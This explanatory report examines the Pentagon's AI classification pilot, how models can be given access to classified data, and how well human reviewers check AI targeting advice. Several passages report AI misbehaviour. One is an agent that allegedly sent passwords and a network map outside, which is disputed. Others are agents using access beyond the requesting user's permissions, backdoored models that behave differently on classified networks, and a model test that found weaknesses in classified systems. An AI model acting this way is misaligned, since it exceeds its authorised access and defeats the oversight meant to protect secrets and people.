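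Existing classification guides are a poor basis for software that decides what is secret. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, said in AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process* (2025) that the guides are usually on paper, so people writing new ones cannot compare them with others. Some guides leave open whether a document is unclassified or top secret. Beauchamp described an AI program called Battering Ram, then being built to digitise the guides and identify their elements. He wanted a database of the conditions under which each fact belongs at each classification level. Software can extract the conditions written in a guide, but if there are none, somebody has to make a new judgement about the harm disclosure would cause, even if the project treats this as data entry.

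On 28 August 2026, the Air Force asked companies for ideas on an Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), also called Battering Ram, and gave them one week to respond. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* reports that the system is meant to manage the whole life cycle of classified information and help the services share data in joint operations.

On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information. It will start as a small deployment of the Air Force's system, according to Lawrence's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon memo orders AI classification pilot within 180 days* puts the deadline in early April 2027. The Secretary of the Air Force runs the pilot, and the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security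 oversees it.

Feinberg's memo blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that trap data in separate systems, slow innovation and delay releases to the public. The Air Force's August notice said that hundreds of officials with original classification authority use old software, which leads to high error rates and frequent over-classification (more secrecy than the rules justify). It also put the Pentagon's backlog of paper records at roughly 140 million pages. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes an earlier backlog of more than 400 million pages. The 2009 order set up a National Declassification Center to clear it.

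If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions. This could mean a register where officials record their decisions for everyone else to look up. That would be a clear improvement on paper guides that nobody can compare, and any correction would reach everyone. It could also mean software that proposes the decisions or, in practice, makes them. Under the order, only officials can hold original authority, so an official would still have to adopt each proposal. But an official who adopts several hundred proposals a day is making a different kind of decision from one who has to describe the damage in each case.

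A model trained on past markings would also learn the habits criticized in the memo. If officials routinely marked harmless budget tables Secret, the model would do the same, and it would score well when testers compared its markings with the officials'. To avoid this, experts would have to judge a set of documents afresh, which would require much of the human work that ACME is meant to save.

Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that the memo is right to worry about over-classification and isolated data, and that most information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do. Allies might also receive more material through the system, and an adversary could get it from those with weak cybersecurity, or piece together something sensitive from many separate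 releases. Wallin also questioned the short pilot and said human oversight "is going to have to persist forever", The Vanguard USA reports.

A single reference would also be an attractive target because it would list what the Pentagon considers secret and at what level. In late November, Stone and Satter reported in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* that intruders had broken into one of the military's largest cloud systems. There is no public evidence that ACME runs on Cloud One, but the Air Force is responsible for both.

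Little else is known about the pilot's progress. On 24 November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported a rollout meant to help the Pentagon manage a growing volume of classified material. As of early December, it is unclear whether ACME has started marking real documents in the pilot. The Pentagon did not immediately tell reporters which AI models it would use, and no accuracy results or success criteria seem to be public.

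### When harmless documents add up

Wallin's worry about piecing releases together corresponds to what the rules call classification by compilation. Executive Order 13526 allows a collection of unclassified items to be classified if together they reveal an association or relationship that no single item reveals and that itself qualifies as secret.

Suppose a base newsletter mentions that a fighter squadron's mechanics are taking an Arctic survival course. A public tender covers the supply of jet fuel at a small northern airfield from June, and an aviation notice closes that airfield to civilian flights in mid-June. Each document is harmless on its own, but a reader with all three can make a good guess at where the squadron is going and when.

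People cannot check for this by hand because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of documents. For n documents:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6

A set of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. One reviewer spending a minute on each would need about four working years for the pairs and nearly 1,400 for the triples. A set of 2,000 documents has about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples.

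AI can make the search manageable. A program could extract every unit, place and date, and compare only documents that share some of these. It would find the northern airfield in both the tender and the aviation notice. It might miss the newsletter, which mentions neither the airfield nor a date, unless a model inferred the connection from the word "Arctic". Foreign intelligence services can run the same kind of search on everything the Pentagon releases, so faster declassification would give them more documents to compare.

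Finding a combination does not settle whether it is secret. The harm depends partly on what a rival already knows, including from stolen files that the Pentagon's software has never processed. Almost any document also reveals something when combined with enough others, so a tool that flagged every inference would flag nearly everything. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, staff can mark a compilation themselves if existing guidance covers it, but must refer it to an original classification authority if it reveals something new. If a tool flagged one in 100,000 of the groups of three in that set of 1,000 documents, an official would have about 1,660 cases to judge.

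A language model's answers raise a similar problem, because one paragraph can combine facts from many files, which makes it difficult to mark at the right level. Under the database regulations, if no mechanism can determine the right level for a query's output, the output defaults to the highest level in the database, and nobody may use it as a source for derivative classification. If the Pentagon treats AI answers the same way, many harmless ones will end up Top Secret. Software that could mark them accurately would be valuable.

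O'Donnell asked in 2025 whether AI makes it easier or harder to know what should be classified. AI probably makes this easier for single documents covered by a clear classification guide. It makes this harder for collections, because it can draw secrets from material that was safe when nobody had time to read it all.

### What a 1 percent error rate would mean

Suppose software reviews all 140 million pages of the backlog for release. In this example, which uses invented rates, 5 percent of the pages are sensitive, and the software misjudges 1 percent of the sensitive pages and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

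| | Software keeps secret | Software releases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly sensitive | 6,930,000 | 70,000 | 7,000,000 |
| Harmless | 1,330,000 | 131,670,000 | 133,000,000 |
| Total | 8,260,000 | 131,740,000 | 140,000,000 |

The software is 99 percent accurate, yet it exposes 70,000 sensitive pages and over-protects 1.33 million harmless ones.

These errors can do very different amounts of harm. An exposed page could identify an informant or describe a weakness in a weapon still in service, and the Pentagon cannot undo the disclosure once a rival has read it. An agency can reclassify information after an authorised release only if its head approves the change in writing for each document and the information can be recovered without drawing undue attention. Those conditions are practically impossible to meet for thousands of pages already on the internet. Most of the 70,000 pages would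 probably do little harm, but a few could do a great deal.

An over-protected page usually does less harm than an under-protected one, and officials can still release it later. But the harm can add up. Allies may not receive a warning, planners may work without a fact that another office already has, and the public cannot judge what its government did. The analyst's note about the Minab school did not help because it was in a system unconnected to the target database, although no public account gives classification as the reason the two were unconnected. Over-protection is also hard to notice, because people who would object often don't know that the page exists. Under these rules, only authorised holders can formally challenge a classification, and the agency has 60 days to give a first response.

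Officials could make the software more cautious. If it then missed only 0.1 percent of the sensitive pages but wrongly withheld 5 percent of the harmless ones, it would expose 7,000 sensitive pages and withhold 6.65 million harmless ones. That is about 84 additional harmless pages withheld for every exposure prevented. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so whoever sets the threshold is judging that harm for millions of pages at once. The order favours less secrecy when officials have significant doubt about a new classification, but an official who expects blame for leaks and none for delays will prefer the cautious setting.

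A human sample check would be much better at finding harmless pages kept secret than sensitive pages released. At the original 1 percent error rates, about 16 percent of the pages the software kept secret are harmless, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain around 160 mistakes. Only about one in 1,900 of the pages it released is sensitive, so a sample of 1,000 would have a 59 percent chance of containing none, and the checkers might conclude that the software was safe.

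A larger sample would give a better measure of the exposures but would catch few of them. If reviewers read 1 percent of the released pages, or about 1.3 million, they would find roughly 700 of the 70,000 exposures, assuming they recognised every one. At a page a minute, this would take one person about 11 working years. Reviewers would do better to focus on pages that mention informants or weapon designs, and to read them before release. If they found several mistakes about one programme, they could hold back all of its files, since software tends to repeat an error on similar pages.

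A short pilot could measure the rate of missed secrets with less reading by mixing in pages that experts had already confirmed as sensitive. With 10,000 such pages, a 1 percent miss rate would produce about 100 misses, whereas people would have to read nearly 190,000 released pages to find as many. The test pages would need to include faded carbon copies, handwritten notes and unfamiliar code names, because a paper backlog is likely to contain many of each.

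## Giving AI systems access to classified information

Software must be able to read a document to judge how secret it is, and a model that summarises intelligence or drafts a plan needs the same kind of access. An armed force can let people paste secret text into an already trained model, let the model search classified files, or train it on those files. This choice largely determines where the secrets end up and who could access them.

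### Running a model, letting it search, and training it

A language model stores what it learned in training in billions of numbers called weights, and answering questions does not change them. When an analyst on a classified network asks for a summary of a Secret report, the computers running the model process the text, which then remains only in any conversations and logs the system saves. A colleague who then opens a new conversation gets a model with no trace of the report.

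How a model is installed determines whether its developer can see the text. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it has no visibility into its models, and no way to shut them down, once the Pentagon has deployed them. By contrast, OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that the company operates and updates, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. This gives OpenAI a better chance of noticing misuse. But software that screens prompts has to process them, which adds programs, and possibly people, that could expose secret text.

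Organisations that want a model to use their own files often rely on retrieval-augmented generation. Fortune (2026) describes a small group of companies that build such systems so that customers can use commercial models without exposing their secrets. The software splits the files into passages and indexes them. When an officer asks which air-defence units have moved near a port, the software finds the most relevant passages and copies them into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. The files stay in place, but the index can hold a copy of much of their content and needs the same protection.

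Training a model on classified files changes its weights. The model may learn general skills from thousands of reports, such as how to read a radar log, but it can also memorise passages and repeat them later, especially passages that appear many times in the files.

| Arrangement | Where the information ends up | Who might reach it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a finished model | The prompt, the answer and any logs | The user, administrators and anyone with access to the logs | Delete the conversation and logs |
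| Searching classified files | The files, the index, and the passages copied into prompts | Also anyone the search software wrongly lets through | Delete the file, its index entries and the logs |
| Training on classified files | The weights | Potentially anyone who can question the model or copy its weights | Retrain from an earlier copy without the file |

### Which companies' models are in use

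According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models, the most advanced AI models, on classified US government networks. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that Claude was still the only model available on the military's classified systems in February 2026. The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use and turned to other suppliers.

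On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists them as SpaceX (which owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined later that day. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the agreements cover networks that hold Secret data and data in a more sensitive category, but some of the companies were still settling the details of their contracts. An agreement therefore does not prove that a company's models are running on those networks. Amazon and Microsoft had already worked in classified environments for years, and San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* notes that it was unclear how much the agreements changed for them.

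The strongest evidence of actual use is for OpenAI's and xAI's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Claude, including everything on Maven. He said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. In August, the Pentagon added a separate deployment of ChatGPT to its GenAI.mil platform. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes that deployment as approved for unclassified work.

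The Pentagon may not have stopped using Claude completely. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reports that in June the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In the autumn a spokesperson said the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. When an interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves room for an exception such as cybersecurity.

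### Need-to-know when one model serves many people

Under Executive Order 13526, an officer with a clearance may read a particular piece of classified information only if they need it for an official task, a rule known as need-to-know. Agencies also divide their most sensitive work into compartments, each open only to approved people, so two officers with Top Secret clearances may not be allowed to discuss their jobs with each other. The need-to-know rule limits how much one spy or one careless person can reveal.

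A fact in a model's weights cannot have a list of people allowed to see it, as a file can. If developers train one model on reports from ten compartments, a user cleared for only one might draw out a passage from another, perhaps without meaning to. Training a separate model for each set of permissions would solve this in principle, but ten compartments allow 1,024 sets.

Even a model that only searches files can combine facts into something more sensitive than any one of them, as with classification by compilation. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Broadcom sales executive Garrett Lee described a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments. A user could ask it which units are most likely to be in trouble over the next 60 days. If the deployments belong to a compartment the user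 is not cleared for, the answer could disclose them without quoting any file.

Agents add a permissions problem. An agent that serves a whole headquarters may have its own account with access to many databases. If a lieutenant asks it for a supply forecast and it uses everything it can open, the forecast will draw on files that the lieutenant doesn't have permission to read. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem.

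In a related case, WIRED reported in October 2026 that a contractor for the consulting company Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code agent to a Pentagon system. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, the contractor's credentials gave the agent administrator rights, and it appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website over about two months. Accenture says independent investigators found the allegations without merit. The system was on an unclassified, internet-connected network. The Pentagon's classified networks have no connection to outside ones, which should block that route, but this isolation does not keep one compartment's secrets from another compartment's users.

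### Limiting what each user can reach

The simplest defence is to run a separate copy of the model at each classification level. A model on a Secret network cannot reveal Top Secret files it has never received, whatever anyone asks it. This works well between levels but becomes impractical for compartments, because there are too many combinations to give each its own copy.

Within a classification level, permission checks at retrieval can enforce most access limits. The software looks up what the user may read before it searches, and copies only those passages into the prompt. Instructing the model to hide a passage from certain users is much weaker protection, because a cleverly worded question may still draw it out. An agent should be able to open a file only if both it and the person it is working for have permission. The software should check both permissions each time the agent opens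 a database, because the agent may open twenty during one task.

These checks depend on accurate permissions. Many organisations give people access to shared folders and forget to remove it when those people change jobs. An officer who keeps old permissions might never browse those folders, but a search tool will look through them every time the officer uses it.

Logs record who asked a question, which files the system retrieved and what it answered. They help investigators trace a leak, and an unusual pattern of questions may reveal a spy. They are also a valuable target, because they show what commanders are worried about. Labels on answers indicate how to handle them. A label copied from the retrieved passages is only a minimum, because the combined answer may be more sensitive than any single passage. The ACME pilot has the same problem with ordinary documents.

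### Training on classified data

Checking permissions when an AI system retrieves classified information fits the need-to-know principle fairly well, but training a model on that information largely bypasses it. The Pentagon nevertheless plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified military data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The training would use a copy of a company's model in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. Material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would become part of a model for the first time.

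Owning the data gives the Pentagon a legal claim, but not control over where the information goes. If the trained copy of the model moved to another network or back to the company, anything it had memorised would move with it. The plan therefore protects secrets only as long as someone keeps track of every copy.

The case for training a model on classified data is strongest for skills it cannot look up. A model can learn to recognise a rare missile launcher better from thousands of classified images than from a file describing it. Training is less suitable for facts such as a unit's current position, which go out of date within days and can be found by search when needed. The type of model also matters, because an image classifier that can only return a label has fewer ways to disclose its training data than a chatbot that will answer any question. An enemy who tested a stolen copy of the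 classifier could still learn which secret aircraft it recognises.

It is unclear whether training on classified data has begun. OpenAI's contract for classified networks has a section headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", and refinement could include further training. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the government blacked out the section's entire text before releasing the contract.

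### Exchanges across networks

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. The memorandum gives the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the director of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to start "joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves". An enclave is a network, or part of one, with its own security boundary. The exchanges are for applications the agencies have in common. For instance, the Navy might share a program that recognises ships in satellite images so an intelligence agency would not have to build its own.

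The clause applies "consistent with applicable authorities", so it does not suspend classification or need-to-know rules. The memorandum defines 11 terms but not "exchange" or "enclave", and it has no specific rule for a model trained on data classified above the level the receiving network may hold.

Moving an AI model between unclassified and classified networks carries different risks in each direction. A model moved onto a classified network could bring in hidden malicious code. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker quoted by IBTimes UK, warned that such code could behave normally on the unclassified network and differently on the classified one. Moving a model the other way could leak secrets. A reviewer can read a document and cut the sensitive lines before it moves to a less secret network, but nobody can do this with a model's weights. Testers can ask the model thousands of questions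 to check for secrets, but a user may later ask one they did not think of.

A sensible rule would classify every model at least as highly as its most secret training data, unless an official accepted the risk of a lower classification. Agencies could then share fewer models, and the rule would most restrict those that learned the most from secret material. It is unclear whether any exchange was running by early December.

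### Bad advice or a leak

Withholding information from a model also carries risks. Suppose a planning tool recommends shelling a wooded ridge where a reconnaissance team from the same army is hiding. The team's mission belongs to a classified compartment that the tool cannot search. The recommendation is reasonable given the tool's data, but following it could kill the team. If the tool could read the compartment, it would not recommend shelling the ridge, but a planner might then wonder why the ridge was left out.

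To protect a secret team from friendly fire, armed forces already have someone with access to the compartmented information mark a no-fire area on everyone's map without giving a reason. Software could do the same, with a separate program that holds the secret and answers only "allowed" or "not allowed". Even those answers reveal some information. If the team is in one of 100 map squares and a user can ask about any group of squares, seven well-chosen questions are enough to find it. Making the prohibited area much larger than the team's real position would help, as would an alert when someone asks a series of such questions.

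The harm from withholding information is easy to overlook, as it is with over-protected documents, and access should depend on the type of information. Wide access makes sense for facts that people need at once and that soon go out of date, such as the warnings sent to drone crews over Iran. An informant's name rarely improves a plan, and a model can usually work instead from a note on how reliable the source has been.

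Very strict limits can also cause leaks. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude account at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents or connect GenAI.mil to an inbox. This is one person's estimate about unclassified work, but a gap anywhere near that size would tempt people to take work to tools the Pentagon does not control.

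### What outsiders cannot check

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, an AI tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes an official who confirmed that a test of an Anthropic model had found weaknesses, but the NSA declined to comment. Finding a weakness is less serious than breaking in, and the public cannot tell which description is more accurate, how many systems the test covered or whether anyone has fixed the weaknesses. These details matter for every arrangement described here, because an intruder who reached a search index could take the contents of many files at once.

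The contracts are hard to check as well. The Pentagon released documents to The Intercept only after a lawsuit. One version of OpenAI's contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they rarely turn down a request. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later, and OpenAI and the Pentagon now say it was a draft. In September 2026, The Intercept (2026) was still waiting for the other companies' contracts for classified networks.

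The June memorandum orders officials to write standard methods for testing AI in national security. This will not necessarily make testing more open, because the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate" and provides for a classified annex.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed list of a target-recognition model's mistakes would show an enemy which decoys to build. Members of Congress and inspectors general with the right clearances can examine such material, but they are few and can tell the public little of what they find. Outside researchers cannot repeat the tests and cannot know whether a reported success was typical or the best of many attempts.

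The Pentagon could publish more without helping an enemy much. It could disclose how many AI errors units report each year, what share of tests the systems fail, and whether officials set the pass mark before each test began. With those figures, outsiders could at least see whether the systems were improving. Outsiders now learn about failures mainly when anonymous officials talk to reporters, as happened with the school in Minab and the Chinese ship.

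## What a human reviewer can and cannot check

Outsiders can inspect so little of this software that they rely heavily on the assurance that a person approves every strike. According to Lyngaas, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". That may well be true, but a person who approves AI recommendations will catch mistakes only under certain conditions, some of which are hard to meet at the pace of the Iran campaign.

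### What an approval depends on

Suppose the software has put the warehouse with the suspected launchers on a list, and an officer has to approve or reject the entry. The officer starts with what is on the screen. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that integrated displays hide the layers of processing behind them, so operators find it hard to question where the data came from or how good it is. To check the entry, the officer needs time and some evidence that did not come through the software, such as a fresh photograph or a report from someone who knows the street.

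The officer must also be able to refuse a target, and has little authority to do so if a superior can put the warehouse back on the list an hour later without giving a reason. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which ought to make refusing safer for an officer's career. A headquarters can easily reverse this by praising the number of targets struck, or by requiring a written reason for each refusal but not for each approval.

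Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports Central Command's preliminary assessment that the school in Minab ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. More supervision would have helped only if reviewers had better evidence than the outdated database entry.

### Checking an answer and redoing the work

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A planner may need an hour to find a route that three fuel trucks can drive before dark, but anyone with a map can check the route in a few minutes. Other answers are as hard to check as to produce. A target file contains both kinds.

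| Claim in the file | What a reviewer can check quickly | What would mean redoing the work |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicles are missile launchers | Whether the image looks like launchers | Searching other images and signals for signs of decoys |
| The army uses the building | The date of the database entry | Finding out who uses the building now |
| Three sources agree | Whether the reports cite one another | Tracing each report back to the person or sensor it came from |
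| This target matters more than the next one | Whether the order fits the commander's priorities | Ranking the whole list again |
| The list has left out nothing important | Almost nothing | Searching everything the software searched |

Research outside the military suggests that this difference affects how people behave. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when checking an answer was easier than solving the problem. In other studies, explanations increased over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotating data corrected fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

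Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, cited an Associated Press investigation in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. She said that a language model used to translate intercepted Arabic for the Israeli military had mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", and that this put people on a target list. Somebody caught the mistake, which an Arabic speaker with the original message could do in seconds. An officer with only the translation would have had no reason to doubt it.

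### The number of errors that get through

A simple formula gives the number of wrong recommendations that survive review:

errors passed = recommendations × error rate × (1 − share caught)

With invented figures, suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 5 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the wrong ones:

1,000 × 5% × (1 − 60%) = 20

Of the 50 wrong recommendations, reviewers stop 30 and let 20 through. If better software halves the error rate but the headquarters uses it to produce four times as many recommendations, reviewers who catch the same share of errors will let 40 through.

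The terms also affect one another. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more mistakes of this kind with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If the error rate falls from 5 to 2 percent, but the reviewers relax and catch only 20 percent of the errors, 16 errors get through instead of 20. The harm falls by only a fifth, even though the software makes 60 percent fewer mistakes.

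The formula leaves out correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly refuse, and it counts a bomb on an empty field the same as a bomb on a school. It is still useful because it shows what an armed force would have to measure before claiming that human review works. The hardest part to measure is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch. As part of monitoring after deployment, the force could estimate this share by slipping files that experts know to be wrong into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject.

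Time limits the share of errors that reviewers can catch. At the pace of the first day over Iran, about 1,000 targets or one every 86 seconds, ten reviewers working in parallel would have about 14 minutes for each target. That assumes one person's review is enough and all ten posts are staffed around the clock, which takes 30 people on eight-hour shifts. If both an intelligence officer and a lawyer must review each target, the headquarters must either double the posts or give each reviewer about seven minutes.

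We can't tell from this how long reviewers spent on each target, because much of the list existed before the war. A target struck on the first day may have had hours of earlier study and a few seconds of review that morning. Dividing the day by the number of strikes therefore understates the total attention a target received. But the total can also mislead, because even hours of study miss a wall built two years later. It would be more informative to know how many minutes the last reviewer spent on each file and how old its newest evidence was.

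### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Nearly all the experiments measure how often people act on wrong advice, because that is easier to test.

The largest study with a military theme is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds to study an image in which part of the aircraft was hidden. After answering, they received a suggestion that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. The instructions described the source of the suggestion as either an AI system or a human analyst.

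People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, the chance that a participant switched answers after AI advice was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those in the middle, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. These figures include switches to the right answer. Participants got only slightly more than half of the practice rounds right in a task with two possible answers, so they were nearly guessing, and taking advice was not obviously a bias.

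Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those rates cover all the easier rounds, but the advice was wrong in only about half of them. When it was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

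Kahn and colleagues probably overstate how often people rejected correct advice. They report that both groups did so in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. But only about half the rounds contained correct advice, so people would have had to reject roughly nine correct suggestions in ten. The count seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change.

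*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, provides better evidence of distrust. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that participants using a close replica of a real targeting system showed strong aversion to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the advice reduced the aversion. This is the most realistic of the military experiments, and it counts against the idea that soldiers automatically accept what a machine tells them. But participants were not working through a long queue while a commander waited for targets. The Australian Army Research Centre also found, in simulations of decisions about lethal force, that participants may give no weight to a tool's data.

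Most of the experiments with trained professionals come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones.

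*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in a pathology experiment. In 560 AI-assisted assessments, participants abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times, or about 7 percent, and corrected a mistake after correct advice 29 times. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice misled them, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

A more recent trial used a language model. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against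 85 percent for the others. The doctors in both groups were free to ignore the AI and look things up, and they had about twelve and a half minutes per case, close to what ten reviewers would have per target if they shared 1,000 targets a day.

These results conflict less than they seem to. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, with much weaker evidence of bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. It suggests that many other participants had no incentive to check properly. But the radiologists were experts doing a familiar kind of task, and they did badly. The results probably differ partly because some advice is easier to check. A cadet can compare a wing with a picture of a wing, while a radiologist who doubts a rating has to read the whole mammogram again. Checking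 advice on most targeting decisions is probably more like the radiologist's task than the cadet's.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. In April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They write that an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to a cascade of human and machine failures.

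An organisation chose that practice. A crew trained to trust the machine, with very little time before a supposed missile arrives, may follow its instructions perfectly and still kill friendly pilots. Either better individual judgement or a different default might have prevented the deaths.

Rejecting a system's correct output can be worse than accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. A rule to trust the machine less would have made that mistake more likely.

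### Review times in Gaza

The best-known figure for the length of a human review comes from the war in Gaza, where Israel's Lavender system searched data for people who resembled members of Hamas. In *AI weapons systems are already here*, Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human" apart from giving a stamp of approval. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted on Schneier on Security, reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 people in the first weeks. One officer could review that many in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 8,600 hours at 14 minutes each.

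The Progressive's *End the Use of AI in Warfare* (2026), an opinion piece that cites a Washington Post investigation, says the military normally required two pieces of human intelligence to validate a target but reduced this to one at the start of the war. It says that at times officers had to confirm only that the target was male. If that is right, 20 seconds may have been enough to do everything the rules required.

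Israel disputes this account. In 2024 its military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems are merely tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, says AI has not changed the principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

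Review times are public only through individual accounts like this one, so we cannot tell how typical the officer was. The official principle and the officer's story can both be accurate, because a commander can make the final decision based on a 20-second check. Kahn and colleagues' point about commanders matters because, if commanders decided to accept a certain rate of error, the officers who stamped the files were carrying out a policy, and automation bias was not the main problem. Training them to be more sceptical would have changed little under the same policy.

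### Khlaaf's objection and the narrowing of choices

Khlaaf calls the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice". She argues that people under the pressure of war accept an algorithm's recommendations without corroborating them, so a system with a human who rubber-stamps its output works much like one with no human. She adds that targeting software is a chain of algorithms, each passing its errors to the next. If four steps are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right about 66 percent of the time.

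Khlaaf's objection is strongest where reviewers have little time and no evidence of their own. It goes too far as a general claim about people, since the West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice and the Israeli personnel tended towards distrust. In the interview, she also said that the baseline accuracy of these systems is 30 to 60 percent, which she compared to indiscriminate targeting, but she did not tie that range to a particular military system. The disagreement would be much easier to settle if armed forces published how often reviewers reject a recommendation and how often they turn out to be right. A rejection rate near zero would strongly support her objection unless the software was almost never wrong.

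Like Annett and Giordano, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems structure a decision before the human gets involved. This objection applies even to a very good reviewer. The formula for errors passed misses this effect because it counts only recommendations the software made, not ambushes it overlooked or options it ranked too low for anyone to read.

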